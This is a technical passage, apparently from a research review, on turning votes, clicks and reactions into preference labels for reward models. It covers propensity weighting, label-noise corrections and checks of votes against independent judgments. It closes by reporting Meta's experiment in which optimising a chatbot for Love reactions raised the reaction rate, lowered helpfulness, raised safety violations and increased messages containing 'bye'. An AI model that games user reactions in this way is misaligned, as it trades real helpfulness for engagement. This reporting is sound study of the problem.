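Newer data would allow a better test of the original study. Mathematics stopped pinning accepted answers in 2021, while Super User kept the pin. If the pin contributed much to the estimated effects of early votes and position, those estimates should change on Mathematics after the pin was removed and stay about the same on Super User.

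## Reweighting feedback by the chance that it was given

Votes on a forum come only from people who saw a reply and chose to react, and they may not be representative of all members. Pollsters have the same problem when young people rarely answer the phone, so they count each young respondent several times. Inverse propensity weighting applies this correction to votes. A propensity is the probability that a person's reaction is recorded, and each recorded reaction is given a weight of one divided by its propensity.

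### Why the weights work

Suppose that N people could react to a reply. Let yᵢ be 1 if person i would approve of it and 0 otherwise. Let oᵢ be 1 if the record contains that person's reaction, which happens with probability pᵢ. The target is the average of all the y's, including those of people who never reacted, and the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ oᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

On average oᵢ equals pᵢ, so each term averages pᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ = yᵢ, and the estimate equals the true value on average. This holds for any pattern of missing reactions, as long as every pᵢ is known and above zero.

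Take the earlier forum, now with 500 enthusiasts and 500 casual readers. The technical reply pleases 60% of the enthusiasts and 10% of the casual readers, or 35% overall. Suppose that everyone who sees it reacts, but enthusiasts are much more likely to see it:

| | Chance of seeing it | Readers | Approvals | Weight | Weighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 0.9 | 450 | 270 | 1.11 | 300 |
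| Casual readers | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The raw share is 275 out of 500, or 55%, while the weighted count is 350 out of 1,000, which gives the correct 35%. The plainer reply, which 40% of each group likes, now ranks higher.

A developer training a reward model can apply the same weights to the penalty for each labelled pair. On average, the weighted penalties then equal the penalties that a complete set of labels would have given.

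### When the weights fail

Suppose that each casual reader has only a 0.01 chance of seeing the technical reply. About five of them then read it, and each of their approvals counts as 100. If the enthusiasts' votes come out as expected, the estimate is 30% when no casual reader approves, which happens about 60% of the time. One approval makes it 40%. Two or more, which happens about 9% of the time, make it at least 50%, and the technical reply wrongly beats the plainer one. The estimate still averages 35% over many threads, but someone with only one thread can't rely on that average.

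The usual remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.1, no vote gets a weight above 10. The estimate becomes much steadier, but it now averages 30.5% instead of 35%. If casual readers never see the reply, they cast no votes to reweight, and more data from the same page won't help.

Weighting fails less visibly when the propensity depends on something that nobody recorded. Suppose the forum does not know which members are enthusiasts. Half of its members saw the reply, so the best available propensity is 0.5 for everyone, and every approval counts double. The weighted share is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%, the same figure that the weights were supposed to correct.

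Doubly robust estimators offer some protection by combining weights with a prediction ŷᵢ of each person's reaction:

(1/N) × Σ [ŷᵢ + oᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / pᵢ]

The estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right, but tiny propensities can still make it swing widely. In the example with a probability of 0.01, knowing each group's approval rate exactly would reduce the random swings by only about 5%, because nobody can predict which of the five casual readers will approve. *StableDR* (2022) is one attempt to make such estimators more stable for recommender systems.

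### Being seen and getting a response

The example assumed that everyone who sees a reply reacts to it. On a real forum most readers don't react, so the relevant propensities are the chance that someone sees the reply and the chance that they react after seeing it.

Suppose the same 1,000 people read two replies, an explanation and a joke. Of these readers, 500 like the explanation and 200 like the joke. But only 10% of those who like the explanation upvote it, while 40% of those who like the joke do, so the joke wins by 80 votes to 50. Correcting for visibility changes nothing, because both replies had the same readers. Dividing each vote count by its response rate would recover the true figures of 500 and 200, but we can't calculate those rates from the votes alone.

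A site can measure the effect of visibility by moving replies around the page, but it cannot randomly assign people an urge to vote. That urge probably also depends on how strongly they feel about the reply, which is close to what the label is meant to measure. The propensity to respond is therefore much harder to estimate than the propensity to be seen, and a method that works for visibility may not work for responses.

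### Search clicks

Statisticians had used such weights in surveys since the 1950s. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel used them to correct for position in search results, with the position-based model supplying the propensities. They judge a ranking by adding up the positions of its relevant results, so a lower sum is better. From clicks, they estimate this sum as

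Σ (position in the new ranking) / (chance that the user examined the result where it originally appeared)

over the clicked results only. A result without a click adds nothing, so the method never has to treat a missing click as a dislike.

The method still works when some clicks are careless. If users click an examined relevant result with a fixed probability and an examined irrelevant one with a lower fixed probability, the estimated sums are wrong, but with enough data the best ranker still gets the best estimate. Each probability must be the same at every position. Vardasbi and colleagues showed that users' trust in the top results breaks this condition.

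Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks, using real relevance ratings from Yahoo. A ranker trained on raw clicks stopped improving as the data grew, while one trained on weighted clicks kept improving and approached the quality of a ranker trained on the ratings themselves. With few clicks, the ranker trained on raw clicks did better because the weights added so much noise. In the simulations, overestimating the small propensities still worked better than ignoring the bias, but underestimating them could do harm.

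They then tried it on a live search engine for scientific articles. They estimated the propensities, the smallest of which was about 0.12, by randomly swapping results for seven days, and trained on 21 days of ordinary clicks. To compare two rankers, they mixed the results into one list and counted which ranker's results got more clicks. The ranker trained on weighted clicks won 95 queries, lost 60 and tied 102 against the one trained on raw clicks, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.006). This is good evidence from real users, although it covers one small search engine and the propensities came from an experiment that outsiders cannot run on a forum.

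### Items assigned at random

A direct way to test a correction is to train on reactions to items people chose and predict reactions to items they did not choose. Three well-known recommender-system datasets support this test. Yahoo R3 contains ratings of songs that listeners picked for themselves and ratings of songs drawn at random. Coat contains the same two kinds of ratings for coats in an online shop. KuaiRand comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, which inserted randomly chosen videos into people's ordinary feeds.

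The three datasets test different things. In the random parts of Yahoo R3 and Coat, people rated the items they were given, so neither choosing an item nor choosing to respond could distort the ratings. In KuaiRand, Kuaishou's users did not choose the random videos, but they still decided whether to press "like". KuaiRand can therefore show whether a correction for exposure works, but its likes still come only from people who chose to respond.

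In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel and colleagues found that propensity weights made predictions more accurate on both Yahoo R3 and Coat. For Yahoo R3, however, they estimated the propensities using a small share of the random ratings, and a developer with only forum votes has no such sample.

### Baidu's search logs

The largest public test uses logs from Baidu, China's main search engine, covering 1.2 billion search sessions from 2022. Experts rated the results of about 7,000 queries for relevance. When the dataset's creators trained rankers on the clicks, four standard corrections did no better overall than ignoring the bias.

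In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) suspected faults in that comparison. The original team had taken its position effects from a software library instead of estimating them for Baidu, about a fifth of the documents were placeholders, and all the original rankers scored below a random order. Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, estimated the position effects by intervention harvesting and a fourth method, and tuned every ranker carefully. All four estimates showed a strong advantage for the top positions, so there was a bias to correct.

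The table gives results for small rankers that used fixed numerical summaries of the text, and for language models trained from scratch on the clicks. "Expert score" is a standard measure that is higher when the results experts rated highly are near the top. A random order scores 6.69.

| Training method | Click prediction error, small ranker | Expert score, small ranker | Expert score, language model |
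|---|---|---|---|
| One result at a time, no correction | 0.221 | 7.55 | 7.25 |
| One result at a time, two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 | 7.46 |
| One result at a time, RegressionEM | 0.215 | 7.66 | not tested |
| One result at a time, inverse propensity weights | 0.214 | 7.44 | 6.30 |
| Whole list at once, no correction | not applicable | 7.84 | 8.48 |
| Whole list at once, inverse propensity weights | not applicable | 7.89 | 7.45 |

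All the corrections improved click prediction, but they barely changed the small rankers' agreement with experts, and inverse propensity weights sometimes reduced it. Whether the rankers were trained on single results or whole lists mattered more. The weights seriously harmed the rankings of the language models, which are closer to reward models. One weighted model predicted clicks better than its uncorrected counterpart but ranked results worse than chance. The researchers trained each language model only once, so some of these differences may be luck.

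Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. The rankers learned from the top ten results on each page, whereas the experts also rated results from much further down. Only 12.7% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. Users may also behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows. The position estimates agree with one another, which makes a simple lack of identification unlikely, but Baidu probably didn't move results between positions at random. If it moved a result because of something it knew about the user, all four estimates could share the same error. The group's later simulations with two-tower models, described earlier, suggest that a correction can also go wrong when the production ranker used information that the new model lacks.

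Users and experts may also want different things. BM25, a formula that scores a page by the query words it contains, got an expert score of 9.54, higher than any model trained on clicks. A ranker that was given the BM25 score as an input and trained on clicks produced a worse ranking than BM25 alone. Quality in a preference label means what readers would favour, so low agreement with experts does not prove that a correction failed to recover it. Better click prediction doesn't prove that the correction succeeded either, as Chen and colleagues' simulations showed. The Baidu logs have no randomly ordered pages that could show whether it did.

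The result does show that success on simulated clicks guarantees little about real clicks. Many of the same corrections had worked well in simulations, where users behaved exactly as the methods assumed.

### Correcting for wrong labels as well

In 2026 researchers brought these methods to reward models. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, aim to train on clicks, copies and upvotes, and they address two problems. Some recorded reactions are wrong, and people tend to react to responses that they feel strongly about. In outline, a loss that handles both is

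(1/N) × Σ oᵢ × (corrected penalty for reaction i) / pᵢ

Dividing by pᵢ applies the familiar weight, where pᵢ is now the chance that a user gives feedback on the response. The corrected penalty adjusts for labelling errors.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, give a formula for such a penalty. Let μ be the chance that the record shows a dislike when the user liked the response, and ν the chance that it shows a like when the user did not. The penalty for a recorded like becomes

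[(1 − ν) × (penalty if liked) − μ × (penalty if disliked)] / (1 − μ − ν)

and a recorded dislike gets the mirror image. Averaged over the errors, the result equals the penalty for the true label. The same idea applies to simple shares. Suppose 60% of users like a response, μ is 10% and ν is 20%. The record shows 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% likes, and (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 gives back 60%. The correction for trust in top results has the same structure.

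Finding μ and ν is difficult. A record of 62% likes is equally consistent with a true share of 62% with no errors. If the error rates were the same for every response, they would not change which response is better, so the correction matters most when the rates vary. Pan and colleagues note that varying rates generally cannot be identified from the noisy feedback alone.

*CleanRM* therefore adds a small set of clean labels, from expert checks or repeated annotation. One network estimates the error rates for each response, and the formula turns the noisy feedback into estimates of the true preferences. The method measures how far these preference estimates are from the clean labels, matching responses that are similar in text and preference, and adjusts the network to reduce the distance. The reward model trains on the corrected penalties. The method requires the clean labels to cover the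 same kinds of response as the noisy ones. It corrects for wrong reactions but not missing ones.

*CausalRM* reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of whether a language model responds safely to harmful requests. It tests its reward models on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. These datasets contain ratings by annotators or AI judges, not clicks or upvotes from a public site, so the experiments presumably simulated user feedback.

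### When a missing click is not a dislike

Someone who copies a chatbot's answer probably found it useful, but someone who doesn't copy it may have found it useful too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, propose a method called ImplicitRM for such data. It sorts every case into one of four groups:

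| | User would act on a good response | User would not act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the response | Copy | No copy |
| Dislikes the response | No copy | No copy |

Only one group leaves a trace. The method has to estimate how the cases without a copy divide among the other three.

It trains two networks on the text of the prompt and response. One estimates the chance r that the user likes the response, and the other the chance t that the user would act. If no copy appears, the chance that the user nevertheless liked the response is

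w = r(1 − t) / (1 − rt)

With r = 0.6 and t = 0.5, w is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. The missing copy counts as 43% of a like and 57% of a dislike, instead of a full dislike. The method uses these shares to retrain both networks, recalculates w, and repeats. Unlike *CausalRM*, it does not divide by a propensity, so it avoids very large weights.

Wang and colleagues prove that the objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. But the data may not be enough to estimate them correctly, because we can observe only the copy rate, r × t. A rate of 30% fits r = 0.6 and t = 0.5, r = 0.3 and t = 1, or r = 1 and t = 0.3. RegressionEM, one of the methods in the Baidu test, uses the same formula for w, but its second quantity depends only on position. The same kind of result can appear in different positions, which makes the two quantities easier to separate. In ImplicitRM, both quantities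 depend on the same text and the formulas treat them identically, so swapping the names of the two networks would leave the objective unchanged. The objective alone therefore cannot determine which network has learned the preference.

The experiments used simulated feedback. The researchers took the ratings in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and called a response liked or disliked depending on which side of the median its rating fell. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, so the user preferences that the model is trained to recover there are GPT-4's. A simulated user acted on every liked response and on half of the disliked ones. The researchers then hid likes at random until a chosen share of the liked responses had a recorded like.

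In this simulation, every liked response has the same chance of leaving a record. But the method was introduced because that chance varies, since people copy factual answers more readily than casual conversation. The proof also assumes that, given the text, liking a response and being ready to act are independent. The simulation links the two, so the assumption holds only if the text completely determines whether the user likes the response.

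The table shows the share of the variation in the true labels that each method explained (R²):

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every missing like as a dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| *StableDR* | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Best other method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

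ImplicitRM did best on this measure, although another method had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The weighting methods did poorly partly because they still treated missing likes as dislikes. ImplicitRM's advantage over the first row was largest when few likes were recorded. On UltraFeedback, it shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of likes recorded rose from 10% to 90%.

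R² can be misleading for preference labels. Suppose that 49% of liked responses have a recorded like. A model trained directly on the recorded likes will score liked responses at about 0.49 and disliked ones at about 0, so the order is right but the scale is wrong. If ImplicitRM's two networks started from the same guess, the updates would keep them equal, and both would settle on 0.7 for liked responses, the square root of 0.49. That is closer to the true value of 1, so R² would rise, but the order of the responses would not change. Real networks start from different random values and need not behave this way, but a higher R² still does not require separating preference from action.

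The researchers also froze the network that estimates t, and R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.31 to 0.22. They conclude that the chance of acting differs between responses. But a frozen network keeps its untrained values, so the drop could also mean that those values were wrong. Learning a single chance of acting for all responses would have been a fairer comparison.

The tests on language models are more encouraging, because they depend on more than the scale of the scores. With reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of safe responses on HarmBench was 83.8% for the simplest method, 90.6% for the best rival and 92.6% for ImplicitRM. Another language model judged the responses. The method may therefore be useful when likes go missing at random, but the simulated users didn't see rankings, vote counts or other people's opinions. On a forum, all of these affect whether a reader who likes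 a reply votes for it.

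## Checks against independent judgments and experimental benchmarks

Labels from real votes can be checked against independent judgments, which are preferences from people who judged items a researcher assigned, without seeing votes or a ranking. This is a better test than simulation, which cannot show whether the labels match what people prefer. Several teams have compared votes with such judgments, but most tested plain scores, and only a few tested the filters and corrections that developers use.

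### Reddit scores and the players of a game

In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) collected judgments through an online game. Players saw two images from the same subreddit, each under its original title, and said which one they preferred and which one they thought had more upvotes on Reddit. The game then revealed both scores. The guessing gave people a reason to play, but the researchers used the stated preferences to measure quality. In early 2017, the game collected 20,674 preferences from 2,660 players on 400 pairs, about 50 per pair.

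The image with the higher Reddit score won the majority in 68.0% of pairs (±4.6 points), compared with 50% expected from guessing. View counts from Imgur, which hosted the images, predicted the majority choice about as well (64.7%).

These figures depend heavily on the choice of pairs. The researchers sorted each subreddit's images into four bands by score: the top 5%, the next 20%, the next 25% and the bottom half. Every pair included at least one image from the top quarter, because test players had complained that two low-scoring images were too hard to tell apart. This rule excludes about 56% of all possible pairs (0.75 × 0.75), probably including those where scores are least informative, such as 5 against 4. But the game also includes many close pairs among successful images. Most of its pairs were less than 20 percentiles apart, whereas two random images are 33 apart on average. Accuracy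 on random pairs could therefore be above or below 68%.

The game also provides little evidence about pairs from within a thread. Each image was a separate post with its own posting time and traffic, and the posts came from 2008 to 2015, when Reddit was growing fast. A later image could outscore a better one from an earlier year because more people were voting. Comparing replies to the same post removes that problem, and the later-but-higher rule is meant to remove the earlier reply's head start. Filtered pairs may therefore be more accurate than the game's pairs, but they need to be tested separately. The game's data are public, so anyone could check whether scores were more accurate for images posted close together in time.

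Many players came from a subreddit about browser games, and they judged the images years after the original votes. Some of the mismatch may therefore reflect different tastes rather than a fault in the votes.

### How disagreement limits any label

Individual players agreed with Reddit much less often than majorities did. Only 54.0% of their preferences went to the higher-scored image. The two figures fit together if most majorities were slim. Suppose that 61% of players prefer the winning image in every pair. A label that matches the majority in 68% of pairs then matches an individual player in

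0.68 × 0.61 + 0.32 × 0.39 = 54%

of cases. A perfect label would match an individual in only 61% of cases, so 61% is the fair comparison for the 54%, not 100%.

Slim majorities are also hard to measure. If 52% of all potential players prefer image A, A will win a majority in a sample of 51 players only about 61% of the time. If 60% prefer it, the figure rises to 93%. Even perfect labels would therefore appear wrong on many of the closest pairs. In the game, Reddit scores matched the majority in about 60% of the pairs players agreed on least and 75% of the pairs they agreed on most. Some of the apparent errors are therefore on pairs that nobody could have labelled reliably, but the scores were also wrong on some pairs where nearly all the players agreed.

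Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that a majority vote is the wrong standard in matters of taste, because it counts an error on a pair that divides people 52 to 48 the same as an error on one that divides them 90 to 10. They recommend scoring a label against one rater at a time and averaging the results. This suits reward models, since the Bradley–Terry formula predicts how often people prefer one reply to another, and a wrong label on an evenly divided pair does little damage.

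They also reanalysed the game's data and calculated that a random player preferred the higher-scored image about 57.5% of the time, compared with the original figure of 54.0%. They then estimated that it would take 2.39 independent raters to predict another rater's choice as well as the Reddit scores do. Although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes, their scores contained less information about preferences than a poll of three people would.

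That number depends on how one pools the raters' answers. Resnick and colleagues used the other pairs to learn how far to trust a small poll. When they instead took the share of votes at face value, so that one vote out of one counted as near certainty, it took 11.41 raters to match Reddit. The smaller figure is more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for labels, because the developer can also use the better pooling method.

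### Why Stoddard's result looked better

Stoddard, who later worked on the game, had concluded from a model of voting that popularity on Reddit reflects quality fairly well. Glenski and colleagues describe their own results as only partially consistent with that conclusion. The difference is modest when both results are expressed as the share of pairs in which the higher-scored post is better, with the majority of players deciding which is better in the game. If quality and score follow a joint normal distribution, Stoddard's correlation of 0.63 for r/pics implies a share of about 72% for random pairs. In the game, which used r/pics and seven other subreddits, the share was 68% overall.

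Some of the remaining difference probably comes from Stoddard's measure of quality, which uses the same votes as the scores. Glenski and colleagues point out that without independent judgments, it is unclear how well a model must fit the votes before we can learn anything about preferences from it.

The samples differ as well. Stoddard compared posts from the whole range that had received some attention, and the median Reddit post in the sample had 38 votes. The game mostly compared successful images with one another, where the scores did worst. Glenski and colleagues conclude that differences within the top quarter are not meaningful. This fits the Music Lab experiment, where only the best and worst songs had fairly predictable success.

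Scores also agreed with players less often in large subreddits than in small ones. Glenski and colleagues suggest that a large forum depends more on its ranking algorithm, so a post without early votes quickly drops out of sight. The evidence is weak because it covers only eight subreddits, but it is a reason to be careful with SHP, which draws only on large subreddits.

### Experts on Reddit answers

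The closest test for written answers is a small one. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields to compare answers from r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians. In 65 pairs, one answer had many upvotes and the other had fewer. The experts preferred the one with more upvotes 62.4% of the time, averaged over the fields:

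| Field | Pairs | Experts | Preferred the answer with more upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 | 3 | 80% |
| Biology | 10 | 3 | 76.7% |
| Chemistry | 10 | 1 | 70% |
| Economics | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| Law | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| Physics | 10 | 2 | 50% |
| Technology and computing | 10 | 1 | 40% |

With so few pairs, the overall figure of 62.4% has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance. The experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time across all the pairs in the study, so 62.4% is well short of what a good label could achieve.

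For comparison with the 62.4%, choosing the longer answer matched the experts 68% of the time across nearly all the study's pairs, including some with a machine-written answer. The experts also preferred answers from a 2022 version of GPT-3 to highly upvoted human answers 61.8% of the time, so even then highly upvoted answers were not a very high standard.

Still, experts are not the readers whose preferences the votes are supposed to measure. Xu and colleagues compared the experts' reasons with those of ordinary paid annotators in another study, and the experts mentioned factual accuracy almost twice as often. A clear but slightly wrong answer may deserve its upvotes under the definition of quality used for preference labels, even if a physicist would prefer another answer. A fairer test would ask ordinary forum members who had not seen the thread to judge the answers.

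SHP includes pairs from both of these subreddits, but the experts did not judge pairs from SHP, and Xu and colleagues did not describe a timing rule. Nobody seems to have published a study in which experts or new raters relabelled SHP's pairs. At the $3.25 per judgment that Xu and colleagues paid, having three experts judge each of 400 pairs would cost only $3,900. For Stack Exchange, Burghardt and colleagues paid workers to judge real answers without seeing the real scores, but they compared workers with voters on the effect of an answer's position, not on whether the two groups chose the same answer.

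### Models trained on filtered votes

*LitBench* uses a timing rule, and Fein and colleagues used new raters to check their vote-trained reward model, but not the labels. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model selected the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers compared the two, with 10 to 13 workers per pair. The workers chose the story the model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the untrained AI judges on *LitBench*, did no better than chance.

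The reward model had therefore learned something that people outside Reddit care about. But the advantage is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories, and the same kind of model predicts Reddit's votes correctly in 78% of *LitBench*'s test pairs. The result may be weaker here partly because stories by one language model on one prompt could be much alike, and partly because some features attract votes on r/WritingPrompts without making a story better.

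The experiment also cannot show that the filters helped, because it did not include a reward model trained on unfiltered votes. Careful tests on *LitBench* do not settle the question either. Li and colleagues, for example, show their model each pair in both orders and average the results, which removes the model's position bias but not any bias left in the votes.

A recent test of SHP was much less favourable. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open language models on several preference datasets. They first taught each model to imitate the preferred replies, then applied direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. An AI judge compared the models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Training on SHP left all three models with lower win rates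 than they had before either training step. Restricting the subject areas and removing duplicates did not solve the problem.

This result argues against training a chatbot directly on SHP, but it is only indirect evidence about the labels. A model that imitates the preferred comments learns to write like a Reddit commenter, which may be the wrong style for Anthropic's prompts even if every label is valid. The judge seems adequate. It agreed with two human annotators on 72% and 76% of 50 comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other on 80%. Repeating the experiment with SHP's labels shuffled at random would show whether the texts or the votes caused the poor result. The cause would be the texts if the results were equally bad, and the votes if they were better.

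### Wide gaps in score

Accuracy in *GuessTheKarma* rose with the gap between the two images' scores. When one image was from the top 5% and the other from the bottom half, the majority chose the higher-scored image nearly 90% of the time. Scores were also reliable when the images were more than 60 percentiles apart, though Glenski and colleagues warn that they had few such pairs.

The cost in coverage is easy to work out for random pairs, because percentiles are evenly spread by definition:

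| Pairs kept | Share of random pairs |
|---|---|
| More than 20 percentiles apart | 64% |
| More than 60 percentiles apart | 16% |
| One from the top 5%, one from the bottom half | 5% |

A developer with millions of pairs can discard 95% of them and still have enough to train on. The larger problem is that the remaining pairs all compare something very popular with something few people liked. A reward model often has to choose among several good answers, and these pairs provide little training for that.

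Wide gaps have not always helped. When Wang and colleagues trained on Stack Exchange pairs, the size of the gap made almost no difference. Glenski and colleagues cite an earlier study of YouTube in which paid raters did not reliably agree on the more popular video, even when the difference in views was large.

Placement alone can produce a wide gap in votes. Stoddard looked at Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within 30 minutes of posting. Whether such an article started on the first or second page depended on the scores and ages of its competitors. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second. Although the articles looked equally promising at the start, many pairs of one first-page and one second-page article would satisfy a rule that requires a sevenfold lead in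 votes.

The SHP card reports that, for its cooking forum, a model trained only on pairs with a score ratio of at least 2 did better on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 than one trained on all pairs. But the filtered training data was also limited to five pairs per post, so it is unclear which change helped. The test measured how well the models predicted which item in a pair got more votes.

The definition of a gap also matters. *LitBench* requires the loser to have at least 25% fewer upvotes than the winner, so a story with 14 upvotes can beat one with 10. If two stories are equally appealing and 24 voters each pick one at random, the split will be at least that uneven 54% of the time. A result of 1,400 to 1,000 has the same ratio but would almost never occur by chance. A developer therefore needs both a minimum difference in votes, to protect against luck, and a minimum ratio, to protect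 against moderate differences in visibility.

### Advertising and peer effects on Facebook

Most designs in use try to remove bias with statistical adjustments instead of collecting new judgments. The most thorough tests of such adjustments come from Facebook, which has run large randomised experiments and keeps detailed user records.

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, used 15 advertising experiments in which Facebook withheld an ad from a random group of users, which gave them an experimental estimate of each campaign's effect. They then ignored the random group and compared people who had seen the ad with people who had not, adjusting for demographics and past behaviour. The adjusted estimates often differed substantially from the experimental ones.

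In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) compared the results of 663 Facebook ad experiments with estimates from two non-experimental methods that used more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes such as viewing a page, the median effect was 29% in the experiments, but the better method estimated 83%. For outcomes closer to a purchase, the figures were 5% and 24%. Facebook shows ads to people who are likely to respond, and adjusting for this much data did not remove the resulting bias.

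Eckles and Bakshy (2021) had more success in *Bias and High-Dimensional Adjustment in Observational Studies of Peer Effects*. They estimated how much seeing a friend share a link makes a person share it too. Facebook had randomly hidden some shared links, so the true effect was again known. A simple comparison overstated it by more than 300%, because friends tend to like the same things. Adjusting for demographics barely helped, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour, such as sharing other links from the same website, removed 91% of the bias. Adding thousands of other behaviours removed over 97%.

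The contrast suggests that a few closely related variables matter more than many general ones. For votes, the closest equivalents would be each voter's earlier votes on similar replies, and a reply's rank and score at the time of each vote. Reddit publishes neither. Stack Exchange publishes dated votes, which Liu and colleagues used to reconstruct what voters saw, but not the voters' identities. Adjusting only for posting time, length and author reputation is much like adjusting for demographics.

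Ranking by votes also resembles ad delivery, since both give more exposure to items that already seem likely to succeed. An error of the size found for ads could easily reverse a label. Suppose that reply A gets 150 votes in first place and reply B gets 100 lower down. If first place adds 29% to a reply's votes, A would have got about 116 without it and is the better reply. If a faulty adjustment puts the effect at 83%, A's adjusted count falls to about 82 and B is wrongly labeled the better reply.

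The comparison with Facebook is limited because advertisers need to know the size of an effect, whereas a preference label only has to put items in the right order. Comparisons within a thread can therefore still be correct despite errors that would make an estimate of advertising returns useless.

### What each design has faced

Some checks bear on preference labels more directly than others. They compare votes with people's choices, test a model trained on votes, or test only an estimate of position bias.

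| Design | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, separate posts | Players' preferences on 400 image pairs (Glenski and colleagues) | Weak overall (68%), good for extreme gaps (nearly 90%) |
| Raw scores, same thread | Experts' preferences on 65 pairs (Xu and colleagues) | Weak (62.4%), with a wide margin |
| Later-but-higher rule (SHP) | Language models trained on the pairs (Banerjee and colleagues) | Failed, but labels themselves never checked |
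| Later-but-higher rule with length balancing (*LitBench*) | Crowd workers' choices between stories ranked by the reward model (Fein and colleagues) | Weak pass for the model (57% to 41%), labels never checked |
| Replies matched on time | Judges' choices between machine-written replies (Gao and colleagues) | Weak pass for the models (62.9%) |
| Deltas from the original poster | None known | Never faced |
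| Constants for items | Downloads in Music Lab's independent group (Stoddard) | Passed for songs, never faced on Reddit |
| Two tweets by one author about one link | Workers' guesses about which got more retweets (Tan and colleagues) | Passed in part (majority right for 73% of pairs) |
| Constants for raters (Community Notes) | Surveys of randomly chosen users (Wojcik and colleagues) | Passed for notes' effect on beliefs, not for pairwise preferences |
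| Several rankings at once | Random swaps of search results (Agarwal and colleagues) | Passed for position bias, never faced for forum votes |
| Ties, rule changes and cut-offs | None known for preference labels | Never faced |
| Instrumental variables for votes | None known | Never faced |
| Inverse propensity weights | Randomly assigned items, live search and Baidu's expert ratings | Passed on the first two, failed on Baidu |
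| Adjustment for many recorded variables | Facebook's randomised experiments | Failed for advertising, passed for peer effects with closely related past behaviour |

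## Evidence from assistants and feeds tuned to user reactions

Even if a developer could correct perfectly for visibility, the votes would still come only from readers who chose to vote, and an upvote could still mean "that's funny", "I agree" or "thanks" instead of "this is the better answer". These problems are hard to study on a forum because rank and displayed scores distort the same votes. They are easier to isolate with chatbots, which usually show one reply at a time and no vote count. If chatbot users' reactions mislead, something other than rank or displayed scores must be the cause.

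### Who reacts, and when

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. On social media, reactions come from a small share of users. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recorded 24 hours of activity by 1,023 X users. These users viewed posts 31,536 times, but the 961 likes, reposts and replies in the analysis came from only 149 users.

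Love reactions are far from random. They cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. This creates a bias that a low rate alone would not, since a small random sample would be enough. Weighting each reaction by the chance that it was given would help only if someone knew those chances.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

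Han and colleagues argue for using reactions anyway. Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and their judgments may not reflect what everyday users care about. Users ask their own questions, and far more of them react than anyone could hire as annotators. Forum votes have similar advantages. A programmer who upvotes the answer that fixed a program needed that answer to work, while a paid judge has to imagine the problem.

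The researchers also had some evidence that Love reactions reflect lasting satisfaction. New users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, and this link was stronger than the one for thumbs-up. However, people who already like a product will react more and return more, so this does not show that earning more Loves would make users stay.

The team trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had a Love, to estimate the chance that a reply will receive one. The model predicted reactions well in the aggregate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the Love rate among real users. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals because people rarely give a Love when the chatbot refuses their request.

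Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on this reward. The other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, came from annotators' judgments. The researchers randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts per version.

| | No weight on Love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
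| Average helpfulness reward | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

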